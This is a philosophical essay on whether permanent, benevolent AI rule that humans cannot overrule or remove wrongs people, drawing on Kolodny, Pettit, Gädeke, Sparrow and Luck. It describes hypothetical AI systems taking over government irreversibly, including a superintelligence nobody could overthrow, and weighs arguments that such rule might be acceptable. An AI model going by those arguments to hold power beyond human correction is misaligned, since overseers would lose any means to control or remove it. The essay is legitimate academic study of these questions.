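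The condition also requires that power serve impersonal reasons at least as well as any alternative, and better than any alternative without a similar inequality. Suppose Marta's scores roughly represent how well a government serves the public. AI rule scores 90 and human self-government scores 60, so AI rule meets this requirement. But suppose people could govern themselves with AI advisers, keeping the final decision, and this also scored 90. AI rule would then fail, because it would do no better than an arrangement without the inequality. If the advisers raised self-government only to 89, AI rule would pass again.

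So the answer depends on which alternatives are possible. Valliere, an anarchist, objects that Kolodny assumes there are no good alternatives to hierarchical offices. A similar objection applies to anyone who defends AI rule by comparing it only with human government before AI. The base case leaves open how well people could govern with AI advisers. If human objections and local knowledge improved decisions, this arrangement might even work better than AI rule. If humans mostly used their final say to reject good advice, it would work worse.

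Under Kolodny's condition of Least Discretion, a judge may use her judgment about what sentence is fair, but she may not give harsher sentences to defendants who remind her of her ex-husband. An AI judge could apply the same standard every day and keep a full record of its reasons. Valliere points out that human officials get comfortable in their roles and stop noticing when they overstep, and that organisations tend to expand their missions. AI systems might avoid the first problem, but the second is harder to avoid because a ruler in charge of the whole public interest can treat almost anything as part of its job. Still, Kolodny's condition is about how much discretion rulers use and doesn't require that anyone else be able to check, so the best AI rulers could meet it more fully than any human official has.

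AI rulers could also do well on some of Kolodny's lesser factors. One is that a state should show equal consideration to everyone subject to it, and an AI government could be scrupulously fair between humans. Another is that rulers should live under their own rules. This would be an odd test for an AI, since a smoking ban wouldn't restrict it, but Kolodny gives this factor little weight even for human rulers.

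He also thinks that those in power should be accountable to those subject to it. Marta's rulers might publish their reasons and answer every question she asked. Kolodny describes a similar case, in which an autocrat presides over a lively public debate about the reasons for and against each decision, and then does what he thinks best. People in such a country would understand their laws very well but have no control over what the autocrat decides.

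### Equal influence when everyone has none

Kolodny's condition of Equal Influence is that anyone subject to superior power should have as much opportunity as any other individual for informed and autonomous influence over how that power is used. In the base case, no human has any such opportunity, so all humans are equal in this respect. Does that meet the condition?

Humans would be more equal to one another in political power under AI rule than they have been in any democracy. Kolodny thinks democracy requires limits on inequality of wealth because money buys political influence. Under AI rule, a billionaire would have no more power to change the tax code than Marta. No family, party or class of humans would govern the others, and no human would have less power over public affairs than another.

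But this equality is among the ruled, and Marta's complaint is about the rulers. Fifty people enslaved by the same master have equal influence over how the master runs the plantation, and nobody thinks this makes them less enslaved. If AI rulers count as superiors, we also have to compare Marta's influence with theirs, and they have all the influence.

Equal powerlessness is harmless only when there is no superior. The inhabitants of a fishing village cannot change the tides, which determine when they work, but this puts none of them beneath anyone. Similarly, Kolodny holds that even if everyone is equally powerless to change the customs and symbols that shape their lives, someone can complain if these give others greater power or authority than she has. If they rank nobody, no one has a complaint against inferiority, though people may have other objections. So whether equal powerlessness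 would satisfy Equal Influence depends on whether an AI ruler is more like the master or the tides.

Giving people some influence might not be enough either. Sharp observes that a bondsman who joins a million others in choosing his next master is hardly less of a bondsman, and that an elected absolute monarch would still be his subjects' superior. Letting humans vote every ten years on which of two AI systems should rule them would face the same objection. In Sharp's reading, Kolodny can answer this objection only because he asks for much more than elections.

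### Control by a body of equals

He asks for control from above. *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* (Bistagnino, 2025) explains how this is supposed to work. Suppose officials have power over Marta, but an assembly controls the officials. She is then subordinate to the assembly rather than to the officials. If she also has the same influence in the assembly as everyone else, she is not subordinate to its other members either. Equality at the top of the chain makes the inequality further down acceptable. In a democracy, the people as a whole are supposed to be at the top.

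Kolodny thinks this works only if the people can decide who holds office, constrain or overrule officials' decisions, and give directives that officials follow. The base case excludes all three kinds of control.

A defender of AI rule could argue that no assembly is needed, because an AI that knew people well enough might predict exactly what they would vote for and then do it. But Kolodny requires a process that gives each person an equal opportunity for influence and so determines what counts as the people's will. In his 2025 replies, he agrees that representatives can act on how they expect voters to judge them at the next election, but they are anticipating an election that is going to happen. In the base case there will be no election, so the AI has no result to anticipate, and nobody can correct it when its prediction is wrong.

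Kolodny also considers voters who elect someone purely because they trust her judgment, and he allows that she might then be doing the people's will by following her own judgment. He thinks this very unlikely in practice. It would be less unlikely with an AI famous for its judgment. But Kolodny thinks elections have to be regular, and a single vote to hand over power forever would leave later generations with no electoral control.

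AI systems could still do most of the work of government while a human assembly had the power to instruct, overrule and dismiss them. They would then be something like a civil service, and Marta would have no more reason to feel inferior to them than to an unusually capable clerk. This arrangement would differ from the base case, though it might be just as prosperous.

Sharp is doubtful that real democracies meet Kolodny's conditions. Politicians and voters influence each other, and it is often unclear who is subordinate to whom. Few voters form independent opinions about most policies. This weakens any argument that contrasts AI rule with perfect self-government, but it doesn't make AI rule equal to existing democracy, because people who control their government poorly might learn to control it better.

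### Could excellent government be enough?

If AI rulers do very well on impersonality and fail on influence, it matters how these factors combine. Bistagnino points out that Kolodny's book is unclear about this. Kolodny says the power of clerks and police officers is acceptable if it has an impersonal justification. Bistagnino asks why the same should not be true of an epistocracy, a government by those who know most, if it served the public better than a democracy would. According to Bistagnino, Zuehl's article "Kolodny Against Hierarchy" (2024) raises a similar concern about the undemocratic implications of relying on impersonal justification. The question also applies to an AI government that really did know best, which would be the strongest form of epistocracy.

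Kolodny agreed that the book was unclear, and answered with two thresholds. Once an inequality of power or authority reaches the lower threshold, people have a complaint unless the power is impersonal and its holders use the least discretion. Flight attendants and professors are in this position, and their power is acceptable unless they use it corruptly. At the higher threshold, those subject to the power must also have equal influence over it. He suggests that at least the upper levels of the state are above this threshold.

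AI rule is also well above this threshold. The AI rulers control the courts, the taxes and the army, and nobody can escape them. Marta would therefore have a complaint however wisely and impartially they governed.

Kolodny's account suggests a reason for having a threshold at all, although he says little about this himself and one may suspect that he put the higher threshold where it is in order to keep democracy. Making power impersonal only brings a person's situation close to one in which nobody is above her. The remaining difference may be trivial when a flight attendant tells her to fasten her seatbelt. But when an official decides whether her son goes to war, the official's judgment about the public interest replaces hers on a matter of life and death, even if the official has no selfish motive. She could reasonably mind the difference more as the stakes rise.

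The argument for a higher threshold is less convincing if the ruler is a system without experience. Kolodny measures how impersonal power is by how closely being subject to it resembles not being subject to another natural person. Being subject to a system with no interests or projects might match that condition exactly, which would leave no difference to object to. If the ruler is an AI person, the argument is as strong as it is for a human ruler.

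Even among humans, the issue is not settled. Sharp points out that the book, unlike Kolodny's earlier work, leaves open whether a society without hierarchy has to be a democracy. Wilson adds that the argument for democracy is open to the objection that something else, such as treating all citizens equally, might be enough. Someone who held either view could accept that people have claims against inferiority and still say that Marta's rulers had satisfied hers.

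### What grounds the claim?

A more basic doubt is whether people have such claims at all. Sharp observes that claims to improvement rest on familiar interests, such as an interest in leading a flourishing life, but that Kolodny names no interest that claims against inferiority would protect. We can explain why Marta should have medicine by describing what happens to her without it, but it is not obvious what we can add if someone asks why she should not be beneath her rulers.

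To explain why a person has a claim against being ranked below another, we would have to identify something about being inferior that is bad for her or wrongs her, and that we could recognise without already accepting Kolodny's theory. Bistagnino and Valliere both describe the theory roughly in terms of an interest in not being inferior, but appealing to that interest only restates the claim.

Sharp admits he doesn't know what the explanation would be. He mentions the damage hierarchies do to people's agency and flourishing, and the respect we owe to agents. Appealing to the damage would be of little use to Marta, whose life is flourishing by stipulation, but respect might help her if respecting a person rules out governing her without her participation.

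Wilson also asks why power and regard should belong to a single kind of claim. Being under someone's orders is quite different from being treated less courteously than one's neighbour, and it would be surprising if the same remedies worked for both. A vote gives Marta some influence over her rulers, but does nothing about a shopkeeper who sneers at her. Wilson sees nothing wrong with a theory that recognises several egalitarian concerns. Marta doesn't need Kolodny's theory to be unified, because an objection to untempered power would be enough for her even if regard turned out to be a separate matter.

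Someone might also deny that social hierarchy is a distinctive kind of wrong, and judge it by ordinary moral claims. Hierarchies would then be wrong when they deprived people of what they were owed or involved treating them in ways that were already forbidden. This would explain most of what was wrong with slavery and caste. Marta would have much less to object to, unless her ordinary moral claims include one to take part in government.

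Kolodny doubts that anyone will succeed in reducing claims against inferiority to something else, and he may regard them as basic. Explanation has to stop somewhere in any moral theory, but these claims are a less satisfying place to stop than an interest in a good life, which hardly anyone questions. The closest he comes to answering this worry is in a short summary of the book, where he asks readers who doubt that noninferiority is a freestanding value to work through more of the examples before deciding, because the case for it is cumulative.

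A single claim against being ranked below another has an advantage over separate explanations that each cover only some of the cases, such as explaining the objection to corruption as a breach of trust and the objection to an undemocratic state as a fear of what it might do. As Kolodny recognises, a sceptic can also give up the convictions themselves. Chickens and chimpanzees care about rank too, and perhaps our dislike of being at the bottom is inherited from animals like them and has no moral authority. But this position is hard to accept, because the sceptic would have to say that there is nothing wrong with punishing assaults on Black people more lightly, as long as Black people are as safe as everyone else.

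Marta's situation looks like another such example. She has no complaint about her health, her income or any use of force, yet many people would still feel that something was wrong. This reaction is harder to trust than the one about unequal punishments, because nobody has ever lived under rulers who were certain never to abuse their power. The unease may come from a fear of abuse, which the description rules out. Kolodny's examples also all involve humans set above other humans, so they can support a claim against inferiority among people without showing that anyone has the same claim against a machine.

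## Can an AI be a social superior?

On Kolodny's stated view, Marta has no such claim. He holds that only natural persons can rank above or below one another. In law, a natural person is a human being, as opposed to an artificial person such as a company, which can own property and sue but exists only as a legal entity. If AI rulers, like companies or the weather, are not natural persons, then Marta has no superiors, however much power they have over her.

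### Why nobody ranks below Indonesia

Kolodny explains the restriction in a draft paper, *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* He says that relations of inferiority are ongoing and involve ranking one party above the other. He thinks the ranking partly explains why both parties have to be individual people. The idea of being equal, inferior or superior in status to Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter & Gamble seems to him to be a category mistake, a bit like asking whether someone is taller than the alphabet.

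Kolodny can explain what is wrong with the position of a company's tenants without ranking them below the company, even though it can evict them and they have no similar power over it. He gives the example of a slave whom a family owns collectively. The slave is inferior to each member, because each has power over him by belonging to the family, and there is no need to add that he is inferior to the family as a whole. Kolodny treats the state the same way. According to Pettit, he thinks citizens can rank below the officials who make the state's decisions but not below the state itself.

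Excluding collective bodies therefore does little damage to Kolodny's view, because he can usually find the superiors among their members. Under AI rule he might find none. A company that everyone had left would have no one to evict the tenants, but Marta's government would carry on as before without any humans in it.

Kolodny uses the same restriction to explain why it helps to make power impersonal. People are then subject to an office more than to the person who holds it, and he thinks nobody can rank below an office. An AI ruler without conscious experience might be the perfect case of impersonal power, because it would be an office that nobody had ever held.

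### Biology, individuality or a possible relationship

Kolodny's examples of artificial persons are a country, a church and a company, so he may not have had AI persons in mind. Whether the restriction applies to AI persons depends on the reason for it.

A feeling can be appropriate to things that had no part in its evolution. Our ancestors had reason to fear falling out of trees, and it makes just as much sense to fear falling off a skyscraper. So even if we inherited our dislike of low rank from other social animals, the fact that our ancestors competed for rank with each other and not with machines wouldn't show that only a fellow human can be a superior.

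Imagine an emperor whose doctors replace his failing brain cells, one at a time, with artificial ones that work the same way. He keeps his memories and temper, and he still commands his army. It would be strange if his subjects stopped being his inferiors on the day the doctors replaced the last cell. Someone might reply that only living tissue can be conscious, so the emperor would have faded away during the treatment. But then biology matters only because consciousness needs it.

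Perhaps the restriction is that a superior must be an individual. Marta's rulers might be thousands of copies of one AI person, which makes it hard to say how many of them there are. Kolodny's example of the family suggests that this doesn't matter much, because Marta could be inferior to each copy that has power over her. A harder case is an AI that starts a new copy for every court hearing and deletes it afterwards, so she never has an ongoing relationship with any of them. But suppose a different nobleman sat in judgment every day and never returned. A commoner would still rank below all of them, because the noblemen would keep their rank after the hearing. Each copy would be gone after its hearing, but some copies would exist at any given moment, and each would have an authority that no human had.

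The law might also group AIs with companies. In *Artificial agents among us*, Laukyte (2017) asks whether society should recognise artificial agents as having rights like those of group agents. Even if it did, that would not settle whether they could be superiors. English law treats the Crown as a kind of corporation, and kings were no less superior to their subjects because of it.

The best explanation is that a superior must be someone with whom one could have a relationship as equals. Kolodny says that a person can be neither equal nor inferior to Indonesia, which suggests that one can be inferior only to something one could also be equal to. This condition excludes tides, companies and offices but includes the emperor, regardless of what his brain is made of. It also includes any AI that can take Marta's interests into account, make demands of her and accept demands in return. Some AIs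 might be so great that humans could not be their equals, but that would need a separate argument.

### A ruler with no point of view

If Marta's ruler is a system without experience, is she more like a farmer in a harsh climate or a peasant under a lord?

The AI system that rules Marta gives her orders, unlike a climate, which can ruin a farmer but never commands him. Kolodny's definition of authority does not require commands to come from a mind, and the system also has power over Marta in his sense. It therefore resembles a lord in both power and authority, and Kolodny's only ground for denying that it is her superior is that it is not a person.

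Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, also deny that automated systems can be anyone's superiors. They argue that anyone who cares about social equality should therefore want governments to replace officials' discretion with automated decisions. They build on a remark of Kolodny's about inherited laws. Many of our laws were made by people now dead, who cannot be our superiors because we have no ongoing social relations with them. Similarly, when a red-light camera issues a fine, no police officer gets to decide whether to let the driver off, and the driver is not inferior to the camera.

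That seems right about the camera, but Sparks and Jayaram are discussing systems that apply the law. They want the people's representatives to introduce these systems and citizens to be able to contest the results. Living people can also repeal the laws of the dead. Marta's ruler both makes and applies the laws, and no human can repeal them. A closer comparison would be a constitution that nobody could amend and that kept adding articles to itself. Citizens governed by it would have serious complaints, because they might have to live under bad laws and would have no say even in good ones. Yet it would be odd for them to complain that the constitution outranked them.

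People might still behave like an AI's inferiors. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that greater power puts one person below another only if the stronger party exercises or endorses it, or if the weaker party submits, for instance by feeling grateful for its gentle use. A system without experience can exercise power, and Marta may well be grateful to it. But people who sacrificed goats to a rain god were grateful too, and if there was no rain god, they had no superior, though their submission may have been degrading.

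Most people would feel uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, even if the sentence was fair. Sparks and Jayaram take this unease seriously. They acknowledge that a machine never has to live under its own decisions and that a defendant cannot imagine trading places with it, but they point out that human judges rarely trade places with defendants either. They put more weight on blame. A human judge evaluates the defendant, but the defendant can also resent the judge, who is vulnerable to that resentment. People at the bottom of a caste system are not supposed to reproach those at the top, and under automated rule it makes no sense to resent the machine, though people can still criticise its decisions.

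Sparks and Jayaram tentatively suggest that a democratic community may need this mutual blame. If so, Marta lacks something valuable, but lacking it is different from having a superior. Peasants ought to be free to blame a lord who is above reproach, whereas Marta's ruler is above reproach only because blaming it, like blaming a thermostat, makes no sense.

In rank, then, a system without experience is more like a climate than a lord. Marta's claim therefore depends on whether her ruler has experience, which she may never be able to discover. She could have a superior in one society and none in another with the same laws and daily life. A comparison makes this less strange. Suppose a woman obeys a voice on an intercom for years and then learns that it was a recording. She can reasonably conclude that she was never under anyone's orders, unless somebody chose what to play.

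### When the ruler is a person

AI persons meet every requirement except being "natural". Like Marta, they are individuals with interests and projects. They deal with her all the time, and she could resent them if they wronged her. Sparks and Jayaram exempt highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will from their argument, because people could sensibly blame it, but they set this case aside as remote from their concerns.

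Suppose instead that humans had stayed in charge and bought and sold AI persons as household servants. Many people would say that the servants were beneath their owners, and that this was part of what was wrong with the practice. If they are right, the owners were above the servants, so humans and AI persons can belong to the same hierarchy, and AI persons could also be at the top of it.

Kolodny could deny that the servants were inferiors in his sense and say that the practice was wrong for other reasons, such as cruelty. He would then need to explain what was wrong with owning an AI person who was never treated cruelly. He regards the enslavement of humans as one of the clearest examples of inferiority, and it is hard to see why the explanation should be different for an artificial servant.

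So Kolodny's reasons apply to AI persons, even if his wording exempts them. If AI persons rule Marta, she has the claim against inferiority that he describes, and they would need the same tempering factors as human rulers to answer it.

### A hierarchy that nobody chose

People can be inferiors even if nobody planned it. A child born into a low caste ranks below members of higher castes, whether someone founded the system or it developed gradually. If people hand over one decision after another and AI persons end up in charge, the lack of a plan doesn't change Marta's position. The case is harder if authority ends up spread across many AI systems that have no conscious experience, because she is then powerless but cannot point to anyone above her.

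In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) argues that people can be dominated without an identifiable dominator. She imagines a mugger with a gun in a park. If the police reliably punish muggers, he is dangerous but does not dominate anyone, because his power depends on a lucky opportunity. In a sexist society that tolerates men who rob women, he dominates the women he has noticed, because shared norms support his power over them.

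A woman in that society might work at a helpdesk for women, live in a community of women, and have no man in her life with power over her. She would still see advertisements that use women's bodies to sell cars, and men in the street would still comment on her looks. Men's understanding of her sexuality prevails, and she cannot change it. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. She calls the many people who sustain the norms through their everyday behaviour "peripheral agents", because none of them individually dominates the woman.

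Other philosophers describe similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Sharon Krause, whose mother insisted that she take smaller, more "ladylike" steps, and suggests that the ideology her mother obeyed and enforced, rather than any particular person, may have dominated Krause. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, applies Gädeke's idea to Kolodny's theory. She argues that an unemployed person has no boss but still has a claim against being in a low position. *On Domination and Subordination*, a paper for a philosophy colloquium, defines subordination as assigned inferiority, without mentioning a superior.

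Much of this fits Marta. Her judgment about public matters has no authority wherever she goes and whichever system she deals with. Gädeke says that people under systemic domination lack the status of a normative authority, someone who helps shape and interpret the norms she lives under. Marta clearly lacks that status with regard to the law.

On Gädeke's account, norms dominate people only if they systematically empower some while disempowering others. The rules of a language, for example, constrain all its speakers but do not usually give some of them power at the expense of others. In the base case, every human is equally powerless. If AI persons have the power that humans lost, the arrangement empowers someone, and Gädeke's account can be extended to cover it. If only systems without experience have that power, the arrangement may disempower everyone without empowering anyone.

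Kolodny asks a related question about who the dominator is. Gädeke says that the peripheral agents are not dominators. It would also be odd to say that everyone the norms favour dominates the woman, because some of them may have no power to affect her. Kolodny would call them a dominant group but not a dominating one, and he treats their advantage as a form of caste. But caste involves a comparison, so someone must hold the higher place. Gädeke's argument shows that Marta could have an inferior place without meeting a superior or knowing who it was, but not that she could have one if the higher place were empty. Icardi seems to accept that someone must hold it when she says that structures that disempower someone also empower someone else.

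Suppose a club reserves its dining room for gold members but has never had any. The silver members have to eat elsewhere, and they may find the rule insulting, but nobody at the club is above them. Whether a rule can insult people when nobody intends it to express anything is a separate question.

Gädeke treats status as a social practice between humans, and sets aside rulers such as a deity or an alien so powerful that it needs no one's support. She argues that no human can gain robust power over others unless people at least tacitly allow it. That describes the early stages of a handover to AI, when officials defer to AI systems and citizens stop trusting one another's judgment. Her claim may no longer hold once automated police and courts can manage without human help. But it would be absurd to conclude that AI persons stop dominating people when they become too strong to need their support,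 so the account should not require human support for every case of domination.

### Who has to answer the complaint?

Kolodny says political philosophy deals with complaints against individual or collective agents for what they do or fail to do. Pettit agrees, but adds that the agent who should answer a complaint is not always at fault for the problem. If a new technology makes people's hard-earned skills useless, perhaps nobody has wronged them, but they can still complain to the state if it could help them and does not.

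Kolodny's paper on the workplace gives the example of self-employed workers who compete so fiercely that anyone who takes extra safety precautions goes out of business. They have no boss to complain to, but the state could set safety standards for everyone and pay for the equipment. A boss facing the same competition might be no more able to help than the workers are. A gradual handover to AI would put many people in this boss's position. The directors of a firm that handed its decisions to AI could say that competition left them no choice. The complaint would then be against whoever could have changed the rules for all the firms at once, usually a government.

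Kolodny thinks that people have claims on the state not to cause untempered hierarchies, and also to prevent or undo them. A government that let AI persons end up in charge without keeping any way to remove them would violate those claims. But Marta was born decades after that happened, and her government, if humans still have one, cannot undo the hierarchy.

AI persons could answer for what they do. Even if they never set out to rule, they continue to rule. Humans in the base case cannot reverse this, but the AI persons might be able to give some power back. A system without experience might also change its decision when Marta objects, but it would not be accepting responsibility, and no one could blame it for refusing.

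Marta could blame the people who built the AI. Sparks and Jayaram point out that the further a designer is from a particular decision, the easier it is for them to say they could not have foreseen it, which may be true or may be a poor excuse. It is a poor excuse here because Marta is complaining about permanent rule, not one surprising verdict. People who build a government that nobody can overrule can know they are leaving others without a say without predicting its decisions.

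Ordinary people might also share the responsibility. In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke (2021) argues that dominators, peripheral agents and even the dominated have a political responsibility to undermine the positions they occupy. She distinguishes this from moral responsibility for how someone acts within the system, and says bystanders have only a limited duty to help. Erck (2023) describes a similar view held by Iris Marion Young, who thought individuals should join with others to change the background conditions that produce injustice. On either view, people could be responsible for stopping a handover to AI even if none of them did anything wrong by delegating a particular decision.

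However, a responsibility to change things is of little use when nothing can change them, so it falls most heavily on people who live before the handover becomes irreversible. Marta lives after it, and if her ruler has no subjective experience, there may be nobody left who can accept blame or put things right.

Someone may still have wronged her. A soldier who buries a landmine wrongs the child who steps on it fifty years later, even if he has died by then. Similarly, the people who made AI rule irreversible may have wronged Marta before she was born. The injury depends on what kind of AI they left her under. If they left her under AI persons, they put her beneath someone. If they left her under a system without experience, the wrong would have to be something else, such as taking away her generation's power to govern itself.

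### People behind the machine

Suppose instead that seven directors of a company can secretly rewrite the criterion the system uses to choose among its options. Sharp notes that Kolodny's defence of democracy relies on a principle called supersession, under which an assembly stands above the officials it controls. By the same principle, the seven directors stand above everyone else, so Marta has human superiors whether or not a machine could be one.

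This differs from the base case because some humans could reverse the arrangement, but it might look the same to Marta. The directors would have good reason to let people think that the system ran itself, just as a bank clerk may find it convenient to say that the computer refused the loan. Sparks and Jayaram say that a bank's lending algorithm that encodes the bankers' interests would simply transmit the will of its creators.

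In an intermediate case, the founders of a system might have designed it to give their own families better hospitals and gentler judges, and then lost all control over it. Their descendants would have no more say than Marta, but the system would give their interests more weight than hers. She could object to ranking below them in regard, like the Black citizens in Kolodny's example of unequal punishments. If those families died out, she would lose this complaint even though the system treated her the same as before.

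If no human is behind the machine and the machine has no experience, Marta has no superior under Kolodny's theory and so no claim against inferiority. Republicans may still be able to object on her behalf. Pettit agrees with Kolodny that nobody can rank below a collective body, but he thinks such a body can still dominate people, because dominating someone does not require outranking them.

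## Is a benevolent AI ruler still a master?

The ancient Romans used the word *dominatio* for the relationship between master and slave. A slave with a kind master might trade, travel and live much as he liked, but only with his master's permission. Republicans think that needing permission is enough to make him unfree, and they now call any such dependence on another's will "domination". Marta also lives much as she likes, but her rulers could stop her whenever they chose. If republicans are right, she has a master, perhaps even if her ruler is a machine that cannot outrank her.

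### What makes someone a master

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes Pettit's 1997 definition of domination, under which one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, or misrepresenting it. Suppose Marta wants to publish an essay arguing that AI rule should end. Her rulers would interfere if they blocked the essay, fined her for it, or tricked her into thinking nobody would print it. But the definition requires only the capacity to interfere. Isaiah Berlin compared the options in a free choice to open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts a door, anyone who walks through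 one relies on the doorkeeper's continued goodwill.

Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean "unchecked" rather than "unreasonable", so even a wise decision is arbitrary if the people it affects have no control over it. A democratic state can fine and imprison people without dominating them, provided that citizens share control of it equally. They must be able to choose who governs and to contest decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. Pettit proposes a tough-luck test for whether this control is good enough. If the state decides to build a prison behind someone's house, she should have good reason to think that she was merely unlucky, and that the decision did not depend on officials' ill will towards her.

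Pettit uses this test to judge a system of popular control, asking whether the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision. The base case has no such system, so lacking ill will is not enough for a benevolent AI to pass. If Marta's rulers put a prison behind her workshop, the decision depends on their will alone, even if they have excellent reasons.

The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind, joining with others, moving house, changing jobs, and owning and trading things under accepted rules. Everyone must be able to exercise them at the same time, so they don't include a liberty to take whatever one wants. Pettit uses the eyeball test to decide how secure these liberties should be. They are secure enough if people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.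 The test concerns people's reasons rather than their feelings, since a timid man may cringe before someone who has no power over him, and a defiant slave may stare down a master he has every reason to fear.

Marta's case is difficult for this test because her rulers will certainly never abuse their power, so it is unclear what good reason she has to fear them. Pettit would answer that someone under another's power has two grounds for concern. One is the probability that the other will interfere, which may be tiny. The other is the power itself, which remains however unlikely its use is. He distinguishes this actual power from the mere possibility of somebody acquiring power over her one day, which is worth worrying about only to the extent that it is probable.

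This answer is more convincing about deference than about fear. If Marta wants a law changed, she can only ask, and the rulers' reply is final. She therefore has good reason to word her request to please them and to accept a refusal politely. A citizen with a vote and a lawyer could also try to change the law through elections or the courts.

### Can a machine without experience dominate?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), most contemporary republican theorists hold that only agents can dominate, because a complaint of domination is a complaint against someone. Bad weather is not an agent, so it can ruin a person's plans without dominating them. It is less clear whether an AI ruler without conscious experience is an agent.

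Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of the world. He applies this to town councils as well as to individuals. An AI that models a whole society, ranks the available policies and carries out the best one clearly fits the description, whether or not it feels anything. But he also says a dominator must be aware of its power. A council's members can be aware of theirs, but an AI without experience can at most represent what it can do and use that information in its plans. That is probably enough for Pettit's purposes, because it lets the AI use its power deliberately, which an agent that didn't know it had the power could not do.

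The encyclopedia gives the example of warehouses and delivery firms, where algorithms assign work, cut paid hours and sometimes dismiss workers, who typically cannot contest the result. It treats this as a possible case of domination without a dominating agent. A republican who thinks domination requires an agent could say that the firm dominates its workers through the software. In the base case, no firm is acting through the AI, so the republican has to either accept that the AI itself is the master or drop the complaint of domination.

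Authority might also be spread across many systems, none of which could do much alone. Pettit imagines someone who walks into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate her as a group if each knows that the others would back him up in taunting her or telling her to leave. AI courts, police and tax systems could dominate Marta together in much the same way, if each would reliably enforce the others' decisions.

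### Pets of a friendly machine

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later welcomed the idea of being the family pet and having someone take care of him all the time. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) thinks becoming the machines' pets would be a disaster even if they were kind.

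Luck lays out Sparrow's argument in steps. We should want to be free, and freedom, as Pettit understands it, requires that nothing dominates us. A friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than we are and well disposed towards us, would dominate us because it could interfere arbitrarily in our choices. Therefore we should not want one to exist. Most of the debate is about whether friendliness could stop an AI's power from being arbitrary.

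Sparrow argues that an AI ruler that interferes only when this is good for us is still a dictator, even if a benevolent one. Pettit similarly objects that a paternalist acts on his own view of someone's interests and treats her own view as inferior. If Marta's rulers ban the solvent she uses to strip old varnish, they may be right that it harms her lungs, but she might prefer to take the risk.

Suppose instead that the AI asks people what they want and listens carefully to the answers. Sparrow thinks that citizens must also be able to check a government's power when its reasons fail to convince them, and to overthrow it as a last resort. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that wanted to stay in charge. Marta's rulers already consult her and often do what she asks, but they are still in control.

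A promise never to interfere fails for the same reason, because the AI could break it. Sparrow says we remain subject to the AI's whims as long as it *could* harm us if it wanted to, even if it has no motive to break the promise and never will.

He does accept that humans would remain free if a friendly AI were unable to want to act against their interests, but he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. He also doubts that an AI with limits like this on its desires would be an agent, and therefore that it would be genuinely intelligent. Luck answers that most people cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

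It is unclear how Pettit would judge such an AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 2012 that domination decreases only when something external checks the powerful party or when an internal obstacle, such as a deep neurosis, disables it. An AI that could not form the desire to hurt Marta might be disabled in this sense. By 2024 he was saying that an agent's ability to interfere also varies with how agreeable it finds interfering, which suggests that a very reluctant master dominates somewhat less than an eager one.

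But an AI that could not want harm could still be a master, because interference can be harmless. Even if it could only do Marta good, it could ban her solvent, move her workshop to a better street and stop her essay from upsetting her neighbours. It would stop being her master only if it could not override her basic liberties, even for her own good. Someone would also have had to decide what counts as harm when the AI was built. If that was long before Marta was born, she would live under that person's judgment with no way to correct it.

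The comparison with pets conveys this dependence well. Pettit makes a similar point with a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose. But the pet comparison is unfair to AI rule in other ways. Owners can sell, breed and neuter their pets, whereas Marta chose her husband and her trade. Many people also see nothing wrong with keeping a dog, because a well-fed, exercised dog is not missing a chance to run its own affairs. Being kept like a pet is objectionable for Marta only because she is capable of running her own affairs.

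### Should we wish that God did not exist?

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Like the benevolent dictator, such a God would interfere only for the best. God might consult us, but we could not remove him from power. He could not form an immoral desire, yet believers don't usually think this stops him from being an agent. Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow's argument succeeds against a friendly AI, it seems to show that we should also hope there is no God.

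Some people do hope this, and they can accept the conclusion. Luck writes mainly for those who would like God to exist, whether or not they think he does, and these readers have to reject one of the steps.

They could also look for a difference between God and an AI government. Luck's argument is meant to cover even a God who could intervene in the world but never has. Such a God levies no taxes and appoints no judges, so people still have to govern themselves, and they can argue, vote and overthrow their kings. Marta's rulers have taken over these activities. Someone might therefore welcome a distant God and still object to AI rule. But a strict republican cannot use this difference to show that God is no master, because God could still intervene.

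Luck's own solution is to reject the first step, that we should want to be free, at least if that means being as free as possible. He describes two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people transform themselves with new technology, and they slowly become decadent. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

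The future in which the AI intervenes is plainly better, even though that AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have under a dominator that interferes only when interfering is right. He adds that preventing a wrong does not always justify interference. It would be wrong to override a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

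Luck finds support in Anca Gheaus (2021), who argues that parents inevitably dominate their children, because removing their power to act against a child's interests with impunity would sacrifice things that matter more, including adequate care and intimacy. Gheaus concludes that we should look for the least dominating way to raise children. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and does not claim that adults are like children in relation to an AI.

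### Does the reply refute the complaint?

At one point Luck suggests that we should object only to being *wrongly* dominated. If so, people with a good enough master would have no grounds for complaint. But he ends by hoping that he would not begrudge the existence of a suitable AI "despite the loss of freedom that might result". This implies that people could still lose freedom under a suitable AI, even if the loss were worth accepting.

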